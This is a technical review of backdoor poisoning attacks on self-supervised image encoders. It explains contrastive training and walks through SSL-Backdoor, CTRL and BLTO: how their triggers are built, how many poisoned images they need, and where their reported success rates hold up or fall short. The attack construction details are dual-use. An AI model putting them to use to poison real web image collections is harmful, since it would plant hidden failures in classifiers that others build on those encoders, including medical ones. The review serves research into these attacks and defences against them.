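# Target-category images in backdoor poisoning of unlabeled web image collections

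## How a backdoor enters an encoder trained on unlabeled images

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden association between a small visual mark, called the trigger, and an answer chosen by the attacker. The classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but gives that answer when the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example by poisoning, which means adding altered pictures with false labels to the training set. Their classifier of US street signs mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it.

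Many image systems now start from a network trained on millions or billions of unlabeled pictures, often gathered from the web. Other people then build classifiers on top of it. An attacker has no labels to falsify but can still leave pictures where the collectors will find them. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) presented the first published attack of this kind on purely unlabeled images and showed that marked pictures alone can plant a backdoor.

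### Training on two crops of one picture

An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, but embeddings can be compared, and a good encoder gives two pictures of geese more similar embeddings than a goose and a laptop. DINOv2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 142 million unlabeled images that its makers filtered from 1.2 billion web images. *Predicting Blastocyst Formation in IVF* (2026) describes a system that uses DINOv2's embeddings of embryo pictures to make a fertility prediction. Its successor, DINOv3, was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), which compares such models on ultrasound scans.

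Training without labels needs a task that the pictures themselves can mark right or wrong, and this is what "self-supervised learning" means. The commonest task is to recognize two crops of the same picture as belonging together. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out a version called SimCLR that most of the attack literature uses as its model case. The training program draws a batch of N pictures. It cuts two random crops from each, resizes them, and randomly distorts their colors and blurs them, which makes 2N "views". The encoder embeds every view, and a small extra network, which the trainers later throw away, turns each embedding into a vector z. For two views i and j of one picture, the program then computes the contrastive loss:

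$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including j. The constant τ, called the "temperature", controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the true partner's share of view i's resemblance to the whole batch, and the loss is zero only when that share is 1. With SimCLR's standard batch of 4,096 pictures, each view has 8,191 candidate partners. If the encoder makes them all equally similar to the view, the true partner's share is 1/8,191 and the loss is about 9. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which pulls the two crops of a picture together and pushes different pictures apart.

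One crop of a goose picture may show the head and the other the feet, so an encoder trained to match them has to learn something about geese. It will also use any easier cue that the crops share. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one picture tend to have similar color distributions, and that a color histogram is enough to tell pictures apart. They suspected that networks exploit this, so they added the color distortion to prevent it. A trigger pasted on a picture is another easy cue, and the standard distortions were not designed to remove it.

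Several methods developed since 2020 drop the half of the loss that pushes different images apart. The DINO family, for example, trains a "student" network to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher" across different views. These methods still pull two crops of the same image together, and recent evidence suggests that this pull accounts for most of the encoder's performance. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained DINO-style encoders, changing one ingredient at a time, and scored them on matching corresponding parts of objects across different pictures. Training with only two large crops of the same picture gave a score of 31.2, against 32.0 for the original DINO recipe. The score fell to 20.1 when the two views were the same crop in different colors, and to 7.3 when they came from two different pictures of the same category. An attacker who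 relies on the pull between crops is therefore exploiting a central part of how current encoders learn.

### The classifier on top

Once the encoder is finished, most of the work of building an image classifier is done. A developer runs a modest set of labeled pictures through the encoder and trains a small downstream classifier on the embeddings. In the usual research set-up, the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, and the classifier is linear. For each category, it computes one weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, then picks the category with the highest sum. Chen and colleagues used this method to reach 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached the same accuracy when trained on labels from the start.

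A linear classifier on a frozen encoder receives only the embedding of each picture. If the encoder places a picture of a bus with a trigger among the geese, the classifier will label it "goose", even if its own training labels are correct. The attacker therefore only has to control where the encoder places pictures that carry the trigger, and doesn't need to tamper with the downstream training.

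### What stands in for the label

*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers by what they know and what they edit. A dirty-label attacker edits both pictures and labels, for example by pasting the trigger on a picture of a truck and labeling it "bird". A clean-label attacker knows which pictures show birds and pastes the trigger on those, leaving the labels correct. A no-label attacker has pictures but doesn't know their categories, and can only choose which ones to put the trigger on.

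These terms can mislead when the victim is training an encoder, because that training uses no labels. Most published attacks on encoders still depend on the attacker knowing what the images show, as a person who searches the web for Rottweilers knows that the results show Rottweilers. These attacks are therefore clean-label, even though the training has no labels. Wang and colleagues did without this knowledge and chose their poisons (the altered pictures) by how similar the pictures' embeddings were to one another.

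Clean-label poisoning works poorly in supervised training. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) pasted a trigger only on correctly labeled pictures of the target category, the one the attacker wants predicted. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one category. Their explanation is that the model can correctly label a picture of a bird from the bird itself, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. A dirty-label attack avoids this problem because only the trigger links a picture of a truck to the label "bird".

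Self-supervised training changes the incentive. The task is to match two crops, and a patch that looks identical in both helps with that whatever else the picture shows. Saha and colleagues suggest that this is why their attack works: the trigger has a rigid shape, the encoder easily learns to detect it, and since it only ever appears with one category, the encoder treats it as part of that category. They offer this as a hypothesis. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a simplified derivation of the same idea. Suppose that the embedding of a poison is a mixture: a share 1 − w comes from the clean picture, whose embedding is c, and a share w from the trigger, whose embedding is t. With c′ and t′ for the same things in the second view, the similarity that training tries to raise is

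$$(1-w)^2\,c \cdot c' + w^2\,t \cdot t' + w(1-w)\left[c \cdot t' + t \cdot c'\right]$$

The first term is normal learning about the picture. The second rewards the encoder for recognizing the trigger. The bracket at the end creates the backdoor, because it grows only as the embeddings of the trigger and the picture move toward each other. If every poisoned image shows a goose, the trigger is always pulled toward geese, so the picture's content links the trigger to the target category, as the false label did in 2017. If the poisoned images show a mix of geese, laptops and ambulances, the trigger is pulled in different directions and may not end up near any particular category.

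The derivation is a sketch, since embeddings mix in this additive way only approximately and the formula leaves out the half of the loss that pushes different pictures apart. Still, one recent finding fits its distinction between learning the trigger and attaching it to something. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, reran published attacks and found that pictures carrying the trigger cluster tightly in the embedding space whatever they show, even for attacks that seldom produced the target category. It seems easy to make an encoder detect a trigger but harder to move the cluster to a chosen place, which is why attacks use target-category pictures.

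### The usual assumption, in three parts

Most papers on these attacks assume that the attacker has pictures of the target category, can get them into the pretraining collection (the unlabeled images on which the encoder learns), and knows that some later classifier will have that category among its answers. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states all three assumptions explicitly. The attacker in that paper collects target-category pictures, called reference images, as raw material for the poisons, posts the poisons online where an encoder's maker may gather them, and picks the downstream tasks and categories in advance.

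Attacks differ most in the supply of target-category images they require. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier methods need several hundred reference images, while their own needs about three, which they paste into unrelated pictures. An attacker can find several hundred pictures of Rottweilers with a short search, but someone who cannot read electron microscope images would struggle to pick out several hundred examples of one structure from a collection of them, which is the situation Wang and colleagues had in mind.

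In laboratory experiments, researchers put the poisoned images into the training set themselves, so their success rates measure only what happens once the images are there. Saha and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly get them there, because checking a billion scraped images by eye would cost about as much as labeling them. But collectors do filter images automatically. DINOv2's makers kept about one in eight of the images they started with, so an attacker who posts a thousand images can't be sure that enough will survive. An attacker can avoid that uncertainty by redistributing a poisoned copy of an entire dataset, but then has to persuade someone to download it.

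It is easy to overlook whether the target category is relevant to the downstream task. An encoder with a perfect Rottweiler backdoor doesn't help the attacker in the embryo system, because that system has no Rottweiler class. The trigger may still reduce such a system's accuracy, as Li and colleagues found when they changed datasets between pretraining and classification, but the attacker no longer chooses the wrong answer.

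An attacker who has one of these may lack the others. A dog breeder has pictures of dogs but no way to get them into the training set, while the host of a popular dataset mirror can insert images but may not know what the pictures in it show. The attacker does not need inside information about the training. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) defines a poisoning scenario in which the attacker knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning.

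*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attacker who alters the weights of a finished encoder and publishes the result. This attack endangers only those who take an encoder from an untrusted source. A poisoner never touches the weights but can reach the customers of an honest company, because the company's own training installs the backdoor.

### Counting poisons and counting hits

The poison rate is the fraction of the pretraining collection that is poisoned, and the category share is the fraction of one category's pictures that are poisoned. If an attacker puts the trigger on half the pictures of one category in a collection of 100 equal categories, the category share is 50% but the poison rate is only 0.5%. Many experiments use this arrangement on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 pictures per category. A poison rate of 0.5% there means about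 650 poisons, or half the target category's pictures.

The example alters pictures already in the collection, whereas an attacker who posts new pictures makes the category larger. If the attacker adds 650 poisoned pictures to 1,300 clean ones, one third of the category is poisoned. Reaching one half takes 1,300 poisoned pictures, a poison rate of about 1%.

At web scale, it matters a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the poisons' share of the whole collection or their share of the target category. In a collection the size of DINOv3's, a poison rate of 0.5% would be more than eight million pictures. If success depends on category share, a rare category with 1,300 pictures might need only as many poisons as it does in the laboratory. Experiments that vary only the number of poisons in one category of one fixed collection cannot separate the two effects, because both fractions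 change together.

The result also has two measures. The attack success rate, as Turner and colleagues define it, is the fraction of test pictures from outside the target category that the classifier assigns to it once they carry the trigger. Saha and colleagues instead reported false positives, the plain number of such pictures. The ImageNet-100 test set has 50 pictures in each category, so 99 × 50 = 4,950 of them lie outside the target, and Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, give the conversion:

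$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = \frac{\text{false positives} \times 100}{4950}$$

Saha and colleagues report an average of 461 false positives for encoders trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, which is a rate of 9.3%. For BYOL, which does not push the representations of different images apart, they report 1,442, or 29.1%. Li and colleagues summarize the same attack as succeeding 2% of the time or less on ImageNet-100, well below these rates.

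The chance rate must also be subtracted from these figures. A classifier guessing at random picks the target 1% of the time among the 100 categories of ImageNet-100, and 10% of the time among the ten categories of CIFAR-10, another common test collection. An attack success rate of 10% is therefore a real effect on ImageNet-100 but no effect on CIFAR-10.

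## Attacks that put the trigger on images of the target category

The most direct way to poison an unlabeled collection is to put the trigger on pictures of the target category. Three attacks published between 2021 and 2024 do this. They differ mainly in the trigger, which is a colored patch, a faint ripple across the whole picture, or a pattern designed by a neural network. Reported success rates rose over those years from about one in ten test pictures to nearly all of them, but the later attacks do not need correspondingly fewer target-category pictures. Most of the experiments put the trigger on at least half of the collection's pictures of that category.

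### A colored patch on half of one category

In the attack that later papers call SSL-Backdoor, Saha and colleagues chose one ImageNet-100 category as the target and pasted a patch of 50 × 50 pixels at random positions on about 650 of its roughly 1,300 pictures. They made the patch by enlarging a random 4 × 4 grid of colors into a smooth blur. They trained an encoder on the whole collection, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels, about 13 clean pictures per category. They then pasted the patch on every test picture and counted how many from the other 99 categories the classifier assigned to the target category.

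They ran it on ten pairs of a target category and a patch, with targets ranging from Rottweilers and geese to gas masks and pirate ships, and with six ways of training the encoder. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all match crops, and MSF also pulls each picture toward its nearest neighbors in the embedding space. Of the other three, Jigsaw trains the encoder to put shuffled tiles back in order, RotNet to recognize the angle of a rotated picture, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in missing parts. The table shows the average number of false positives on pictures carrying the patch, with the rate out of 4,950 in brackets.

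| Training method | Clean encoder, 1% of labels | Poisoned encoder, 1% of labels | Poisoned encoder, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 (0.5%) | 461 (9.3%) | 606 (12.2%) |
| BYOL | 15 (0.3%) | 1,442 (29.1%) | 1,872 (37.8%) |
| MSF | 13 (0.3%) | 830 (16.8%) | 1,491 (30.1%) |
| Jigsaw | 47 (1.0%) | 58 (1.2%) | 46 (0.9%) |
| RotNet | 49 (1.0%) | 63 (1.3%) | 32 (0.6%) |
| MAE | 13 (0.3%) | 82 (1.7%) | – |

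The poisoned encoders did as well as the clean ones on images without the patch, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack to the victim.

Results varied widely between target categories, so an attacker who cares about one category can't count on getting the average. With BYOL, the gas mask backdoor produced 3,682 false positives (74%), while the vacuum cleaner backdoor produced 289 (6%). With MSF, the ambulance backdoor reached 51%, while the Rottweiler backdoor produced 14 false positives, one fewer than the clean encoder. No target was easy for every method. Because each category was always paired with its own patch, we can't tell whether the gas mask backdoor did well because of its category or its patch.

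The attack's success also depends on how many labels the victim uses to train the classifier. Saha and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers with ten times as many labels, and average success rose for all three crop-matching methods. False positives from the MSF backdoor for geese rose from 607 to 3,379. The encoder and its poisoned images were the same in both cases, so a weak attack result with few labels doesn't show that an encoder is safe.

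The weak results for Jigsaw, RotNet and MAE are poor evidence that the attack exploits the matching of crops, though they are consistent with that idea. Jigsaw and RotNet produced bad encoders, with about 20% accuracy on clean pictures compared with 50–60% for the crop-matching methods, and a trigger is hard to associate with a category that the encoder barely separates from the others. For MAE, the experimenters used a different kind of network and retrained all of it on the labeled pictures, whereas the other encoders stayed frozen. They note that the retraining could explain the result.

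The attack's success dropped quickly as the number of poisons decreased. Using MoCo v2, Saha and colleagues found an average of 1,683 false positives (34%) at a poison rate of 1%, where every picture of the category carries a patch. Halving the number of poisons cut false positives by more than two thirds. At 0.05%, about 65 pictures, the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder. The researchers suggest that a few hundred poisons might still suffice in a much larger collection that holds more pictures of the category.

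Saha and colleagues' own larger experiment gives that hope little support. They put the patch on every Rottweiler picture in the full ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories and 1.3 million pictures. That was again about 1,300 pictures, but only 0.1% of the total. On 49,950 test pictures outside the target category, the poisoned encoder produced 1,013 false positives, a success rate of 2.0%, against 52 for a clean encoder. (Li and colleagues' statement that the attack works 2% of the time or less may come from this test, although they attach it to ImageNet-100.) Part of the drop comes from the finer categories. The five most common answers for pictures with the patch were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler, so the trigger seems to have moved pictures toward dogs in general. Random guessing also hits the target ten times less often than on ImageNet-100. The backdoor was about 20 times better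 than chance on ImageNet-1k and 34 times better on ImageNet-100, a much smaller gap than the one between their success rates of 2% and 34%.

### One crop or both

The obvious explanation for why the encoder associates the patch with Rottweilers is that a random crop often cuts the patch out of one view. Training then pulls the representations of a Rottweiler with the patch and a Rottweiler without it together, so the encoder learns to treat the patch as a substitute for the dog. Saha and colleagues instead hypothesize that both crops contain the patch and the encoder learns to treat it as part of the Rottweiler.

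To decide between these explanations, they changed MoCo v2 so that one view in each training pair always came from the poisoned picture and the other from a clean copy. If the obvious explanation were right, this should have been an ideal attack, but false positives fell from 461 to 52. They then added the patch to another 0.5% of the collection, drawn from random categories, and kept it in both views so that the encoder would at least learn to detect it. With this addition, there were 47 false positives.

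It is not hard to see why the one-sided version fails. Both crops show a Rottweiler, so the encoder can match them by the dog alone, and any response to the patch only makes the match worse. Training therefore teaches the encoder to ignore it. The formula that Li and colleagues use for the embedding of a poison helps to make this precise. In that formula a share w of the embedding comes from the trigger t and the rest from the clean picture c. When only the first view carries the trigger, the similarity that training tries to raise becomes

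$$(1-w)\,c \cdot c' + w\,t \cdot c'$$

Here w measures how strongly the encoder responds to the trigger. If w were fixed, the formula would predict a strong backdoor, because the trigger could lower the loss only by moving toward the target category. But training can push w to zero without raising the loss. If both views carry the trigger, the formula has another term, w² t · t′, which makes responding to the trigger lower the loss. On this reading, the encoder associates the patch with a category only after responding to the patch has become useful for lowering the loss.

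A test by Li and colleagues supports this. When they fixed the patch in the lower right corner, which random crops usually cut off, SSL-Backdoor fell to chance level on all three of their image collections. With the patch in random positions, it had reached 33–53% on CIFAR-10.

In each training pair of the one-sided control, the crop with the patch also showed the dog. The control therefore does not test pairs in which one crop shows only the trigger and the other only the target object, so that the encoder has no dog to match in both. Zhang and colleagues' attack, which pastes reference images into unrelated pictures, aims to create such pairs.

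### CTRL: a ripple that survives cropping

A patch is a bad choice of trigger if both crops must contain it, because it sits in one place. CTRL, an attack designed by Li and colleagues, uses a trigger that covers the whole picture. The attack first splits the picture into a brightness channel and two color channels, and leaves the brightness unchanged because people are bad at noticing small changes of color. It then uses a standard calculation, the discrete cosine transform, to rewrite each color channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It adds a fixed amount to two of these waves and reverses the calculation. This produces a regular ripple in the colors that is too faint to see, and almost any crop will contain some of it.

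The ripple can differ in strength between the poisons and the test pictures. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues added 50 units to the waves in the poisons, to keep them inconspicuous, and 100 units in the test pictures. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 62–85% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, 42–84% on CIFAR-100, and 20–39% on ImageNet-100, whose pictures they had shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. On clean encoders, its success rate was near chance, at 10–12% on CIFAR-10 and below 2% on the other two datasets.

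The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 99% or more, but this required raising the test-time strength to 250, five times the strength in the poisons. With a strength of 50 in both, the success rate on the same test was 36%. Raising the test-time strength has no downside for the attacker during training, since the poisons don't change, but it makes the altered test picture easier to spot.

The attack again succeeded less often with fewer poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, cutting them from 500 to 50 lowered the success rate by 61 percentage points, to roughly 24%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset, or 250 images, gave a success rate close to 50%. The paper gives the number of images as 100 because of an arithmetic error.

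Li and colleagues also try to prove that this kind of training has to produce a backdoor. Suppose that training has gone well, so that two views of a poison have a similarity of at least 1 − ε for some small ε. Suppose too that the trigger looks identical in both views, so that t · t′ = 1. The similarity of the two clean views, c · c′, can't exceed 1, so the part of the formula that links trigger and picture has to supply the rest:

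$$w(1-w)\left[c \cdot t' + t \cdot c'\right] \ge (1-\varepsilon) - (1-w)^2 - w^2 = 2w(1-w) - \varepsilon$$

Dividing by 2w(1 − w) shows that the trigger's similarity to a target picture is at least 1 − ε/(2w(1 − w)). Now put the trigger on a picture of something else, whose own embedding is at right angles to the target's. Only the trigger's share w counts toward the similarity with the target category, which on average is therefore at least

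$$w - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-w)}$$

For ε = 0.1, this guarantees a similarity of 0.40 when the trigger makes up half of the embedding. The guarantee peaks at about 0.55, with w near 0.78, and disappears by w = 0.95. So a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. If it dominates the embedding, the encoder can match the two views by the trigger alone, without connecting it to the target category.

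However, the proof assumes much of its conclusion. It treats every embedding as a vector of length 1, and a weighted average of two such vectors has length 1 only if they point in the same direction. So if a poisoned image's embedding has length 1 and is a weighted average of the trigger's and the picture's embeddings, those two embeddings must already point in the same direction.

Li and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from all categories and found each one's 100 nearest neighbors among clean pictures. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of neighbors from the target category rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate also rose and fell, with a slight lag. When they poisoned a classifier trained on labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. The decline at high strength is hard to explain unless the backdoor depends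 on where the encoder places the pictures.

### BLTO: a trigger designed against a practice encoder

Li and colleagues chose their frequencies by rule of thumb and say that a better trigger probably exists. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used optimization to search for one in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*. They first investigated why existing triggers did so poorly by tracking how close the average image with a trigger was to the average target image throughout a SimCLR training run on CIFAR-10. Neither SSL-Backdoor nor CTRL brought the two close together.

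They attribute this to the half of the loss that pushes different images apart. The several hundred poisoned images are different pictures with the same trigger, so training pushes them away from one another and weakens whatever they share. Saha and colleagues' 2021 results fit this explanation, since BYOL, whose loss does not push images apart, was three times as vulnerable to the patch as MoCo v2.

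In the attack that Sun and colleagues built, BLTO, a small neural network called the generator adds the trigger. It draws a different faint pattern on each picture and may change no color value by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The attacker trains it with the help of a practice encoder, which stands in for the victim's:

$$\max_{g}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(g(x)),\, f(r)\big) \quad \text{where } f \text{ minimizes the training loss on } D \cup g(R)$$

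Here g is the generator, f the practice encoder, x any picture, and r a picture from R, the attacker's reference images of the target category. D is the rest of the collection. The program alternates between training f for some steps on D and the current poisons, g(R), as the victim would, and holding f fixed while it adjusts g so that f maps pictures with the trigger closer to the reference images. It periodically restarts f from scratch to keep g from producing a trigger that works on only one encoder.

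At a poison rate of 1%, Sun and colleagues report attack success rates of 85–95% on CIFAR-10, 86–92% on CIFAR-100 and 96–99.8% on ImageNet-100. The practice encoder can differ from the victim's. Dai and colleagues, whose 2026 paper repeats published attacks of this kind, describe the two as having the same architecture, but Sun and colleagues designed a trigger on one network and reached 87–93% on seven others. On ImageNet-100, a trigger designed on a ResNet reached 83% against a vision transformer, a very different kind of network.

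BLTO's trigger also survives blurring. Many training programs blur their crops, but Li and colleagues had left this step out of theirs. When Sun and colleagues added blur to the victim's training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 36% to 1%, while BLTO's stayed at 99%.

In one check, they added an unoptimized generator's output to the same 500 truck pictures and trained CIFAR-10 encoders on the result. The success rate was 12–13%, hardly better than guessing, which shows how little the poisons achieve with an arbitrary pattern. A generator that learned to move pictures toward trucks but skipped the simulated training reached 72% with SimCLR, 60% with BYOL and 17% with SimSiam, which, like BYOL, doesn't explicitly push different images apart. When the generator both learned to move pictures toward trucks and used the simulated training, the success rate was at least 85% with all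 three methods, to the nearest whole number.

### How much of the category the attacks use

None of this reduced the number of target-category pictures. The next table compares the three attacks. Poisoning 1% of the pictures uses a whole category in the 100-category collections, but only 500 of a category's 5,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Collection | Target-category pictures with the trigger | Poison rate | Category share | Attack success rate |
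|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | about 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 9–29% |
| SSL-Backdoor (MoCo v2) | ImageNet-100 | about 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| SSL-Backdoor (MoCo v2) | ImageNet-1k | about 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% | 2% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 62–85% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 100% | 42–84% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | about 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 20–39% |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 85–95% |
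| BLTO | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 100% | 86–92% |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | about 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 96–99.8% |

In six of the nine rows, the encoder never sees a clean image of the target category during pretraining. Sun and colleagues make this clear in an appendix, where they list their reference images as all 500 of CIFAR-100's apple images and 1,300 nautilus images from ImageNet-100. This would be unusual on the web, where poisoned images would be added to the clean ones rather than replace them.

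The table also allows two rough comparisons of whether category share or poison rate decides the outcome. CTRL's 500 poisons are 1% of both CIFAR collections, but they make up a tenth of a category in CIFAR-10 and a full category in CIFAR-100. If category share were decisive, CIFAR-100 should have been far easier to attack. After subtracting the clean encoders' rates, success was lower on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR (68% against 75%) and BYOL (42% against 50%), and higher with SimSiam (83% against 63%). SSL-Backdoor has two runs that each poisoned a full category with the same number of poisons. Success dropped from 34% to 2% when the poison rate was cut to a tenth.

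Both comparisons suggest that the poison rate matters more, which would be bad news for anyone trying to poison a billion pictures. I would not put much weight on them, though, 

because each one also changes the collection and the number of categories, and because single runs of these experiments are noisy. A test by Li and colleagues gives an idea of the noise. They compared three rules for choosing which target-category pictures to poison: at random, closest to the center of the category, or one from each of many clusters. On CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, the rules gave success rates of 69%, 78% and 55%. But a CIFAR-100 category has only 500 training pictures, and a poison rate of 1% uses them all. If Li and colleagues kept to that rate, the three rules picked the same pictures, and a spread of 23 points is what chance alone produces.

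### A trigger that works without poisons

A more basic problem with BLTO's high success rates is that its trigger succeeds 80–90% of the time even on encoders that nobody has poisoned, according to Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. They attribute this to the trigger looking too much like the target category. Sun and colleagues had noticed the same resemblance but counted it as a strength. The pattern their generator drew for the nautilus, a shellfish with many arms, had tentacle-like shapes.

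The generator learns to change any picture so that the practice encoder places it near, for example, trucks. Encoders trained on similar pictures tend to pick up similar features, so a pattern that has this effect on the practice encoder may well have it on a clean encoder too. Researchers have long known of such patterns in ordinary classifiers, where they are called adversarial perturbations. They require no access to the training data of the model under attack.

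Chen and colleagues report BLTO's success rates with and without a correction for the trigger's effect on a clean encoder. They don't give the formula, but if they simply subtracted the clean encoder's rate, that rate is the difference between the two reported figures. It would then be 81–90% on CIFAR-10 across four training methods, in line with their statement, but only 9–31% on ImageNet-100. With MoCo v2, for example, poisoning raised BLTO's success from 86% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 11% to 45% on ImageNet-100. So the objection is very strong for CIFAR-10, where an attacker could leave out the poisons and lose little. On ImageNet-100, most of BLTO's success still came from the poisons, although it succeeded far less often than in Sun and colleagues' own experiments.

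The subtraction is a slightly unfair measure of the poisons' effect on CIFAR-10. The trigger already works on 86% of pictures without poisoning, so poisoning could add at most 14 points, and it added 13. Chen and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, which does worse than BLTO on CIFAR-10 before the subtraction and better after it. They used about 2,500 poisons there, which is half of the category and five times as many as Sun and colleagues used. (They call this a poison rate of 0.5%, but it is 5%.) The clean encoder's rate involves no poisons, so none of this affects it.

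Sun and colleagues report success rates at the level of guessing, about 10% on CIFAR-10, for encoders without a backdoor. These figures would directly contradict that rate if the test pictures carried BLTO's trigger, but the paper gives one set of figures for three attacks with different triggers and doesn't specify which trigger, if any, the pictures carried. A table in the appendix has an almost certain printing error, a 91% success rate for a MoCo encoder without a backdoor, which would otherwise support Chen and colleagues' result. The table's contents seem to have been swapped with those of the neighboring table, which has 10% in the matching position.

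The triggers in the older attacks had little effect on clean encoders. Saha and colleagues' patch fooled clean encoders trained with the three crop-matching methods on fewer than 0.5% of pictures, and the success rate of Li and colleagues' trigger on clean encoders was close to chance. Success in those experiments therefore depended on the poisons. With BLTO on CIFAR-10, the target-category pictures are mainly useful for designing the trigger, and the attacker may not need to get any of them into the collection.

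That would also change what BLTO's resistance to defenses means. The owner of a suspect encoder can clean it by distillation, which means training a new encoder to imitate it on clean pictures only. The new encoder never sees the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the backdoor. When Saha and colleagues tried this on their strongest MoCo v2 backdoors, false positives dropped from 1,683 to 38. Sun and colleagues distilled an encoder that they had attacked with BLTO, and the trigger still worked 81% of the time, which they took as a sign that the backdoor was robust. But Chen and colleagues' figures imply that the trigger works about as often on a clean CIFAR-10 encoder. The distillation may therefore have removed the backdoor completely, and the trigger may still have worked because it never needed one.

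## Poisons drawn from random or related categories

Besides attacking single categories, Saha and colleagues tested an attack that ignores category. They pasted a patch on about 6,500 randomly chosen images, 5% of ImageNet-100. As in their main experiment, they then trained an encoder with MoCo v2 and a linear classifier on 1% of the labels. Because the poisoned images came from across the dataset, they didn't expect the classifier's errors to concentrate in any one category, so they measured how much accuracy it lost when test images carried the patch.

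### Ten times the poisons for the same damage

With the random poisons, accuracy on patched pictures averaged 41.7% over five patches, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder, a loss of 4.9 points. In the main experiment, about 650 poisons from a single category caused almost exactly the same loss with the same five patches. A patch lowers even a clean encoder's accuracy by nearly four points, probably because it covers part of the picture. The table gives the accuracy lost on patched pictures, in percentage points, compared with a clean encoder.

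| Patch number | About 6,500 random poisons | About 650 poisons from one category | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.9 | 11.3 | Rottweiler |
| 12 | −0.1 | 0.7 | ambulance |
| 14 | 4.1 | 5.2 | laptop |
| 16 | 1.7 | 5.0 | pirate ship |
| 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 | vacuum cleaner |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.8 | |

Saha and colleagues write that random poisons did much less damage than the targeted attack despite their greater number. That claim fits their strongest targeted attack but not these figures. The strongest attack put the patch on all 1,300 or so pictures of a category and lowered accuracy on patched pictures by about 15 points, to 31.8%, with a fifth as many poisons as the random attack.

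The average for random poisons depends heavily on one patch. Accuracy was 30.6% with patch 10 and 42.6–46.5% with the other four, and without patch 10 the average drop in accuracy is only 2.2 points. Patch 10 also did the most damage in the targeted attack, and patch 12 did the least in both attacks. This suggests that some of the variation between target categories in the main experiment came from the patches, which differed by category. The evidence is limited, since there were only five patches and one run of each.

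Poisoning can also lower accuracy without creating a backdoor that produces a chosen answer. An encoder that responds strongly to a patch has less of its embedding left for the rest of the picture, so the classifier can make more errors without favoring any category. Saha and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the random poisons caused, but Wang and colleagues found that random poisons had an attack success rate of about 1%, which is chance level, in most of their ImageNet-100 runs.

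The random attack can be seen as a hundred small targeted attacks with the same patch. Each category receives about 65 poisons, a number that had almost no effect when Saha and colleagues targeted a single category.

### Ten kinds of cat

Poisoning images from several similar categories still produced a backdoor. In a test on ImageNet-1k, Saha and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to choose ten kinds of cat: Persian, Siamese, tabby, tiger and Egyptian cats, cougars, tigers, lynxes, snow leopards and jaguars. They put the trigger on a tenth of the images in each category, about 130 per category, which poisoned 0.1% of the dataset.

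Five of the ten most common wrong answers on triggered test pictures were kinds of cat. Egyptian cat had the most false positives, at 1,538, followed by tabby with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The Rottweiler backdoor on the same collection had produced 1,013 false positives, with every Rottweiler picture poisoned. Egyptian cat had more false positives with about a tenth as many poisoned pictures, presumably because the poisoned pictures of other cats added to the effect.

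At most 500 of these false positives could be one kind of cat mistaken for another, because ImageNet-1k has 50 test pictures for each of the ten kinds. The top three answers add up to 2,707, so at least 2,207 of those pictures showed none of the ten. That is about 4.5% of all test pictures that show none of the ten kinds, more than twice the Rottweiler backdoor's 2.0%.

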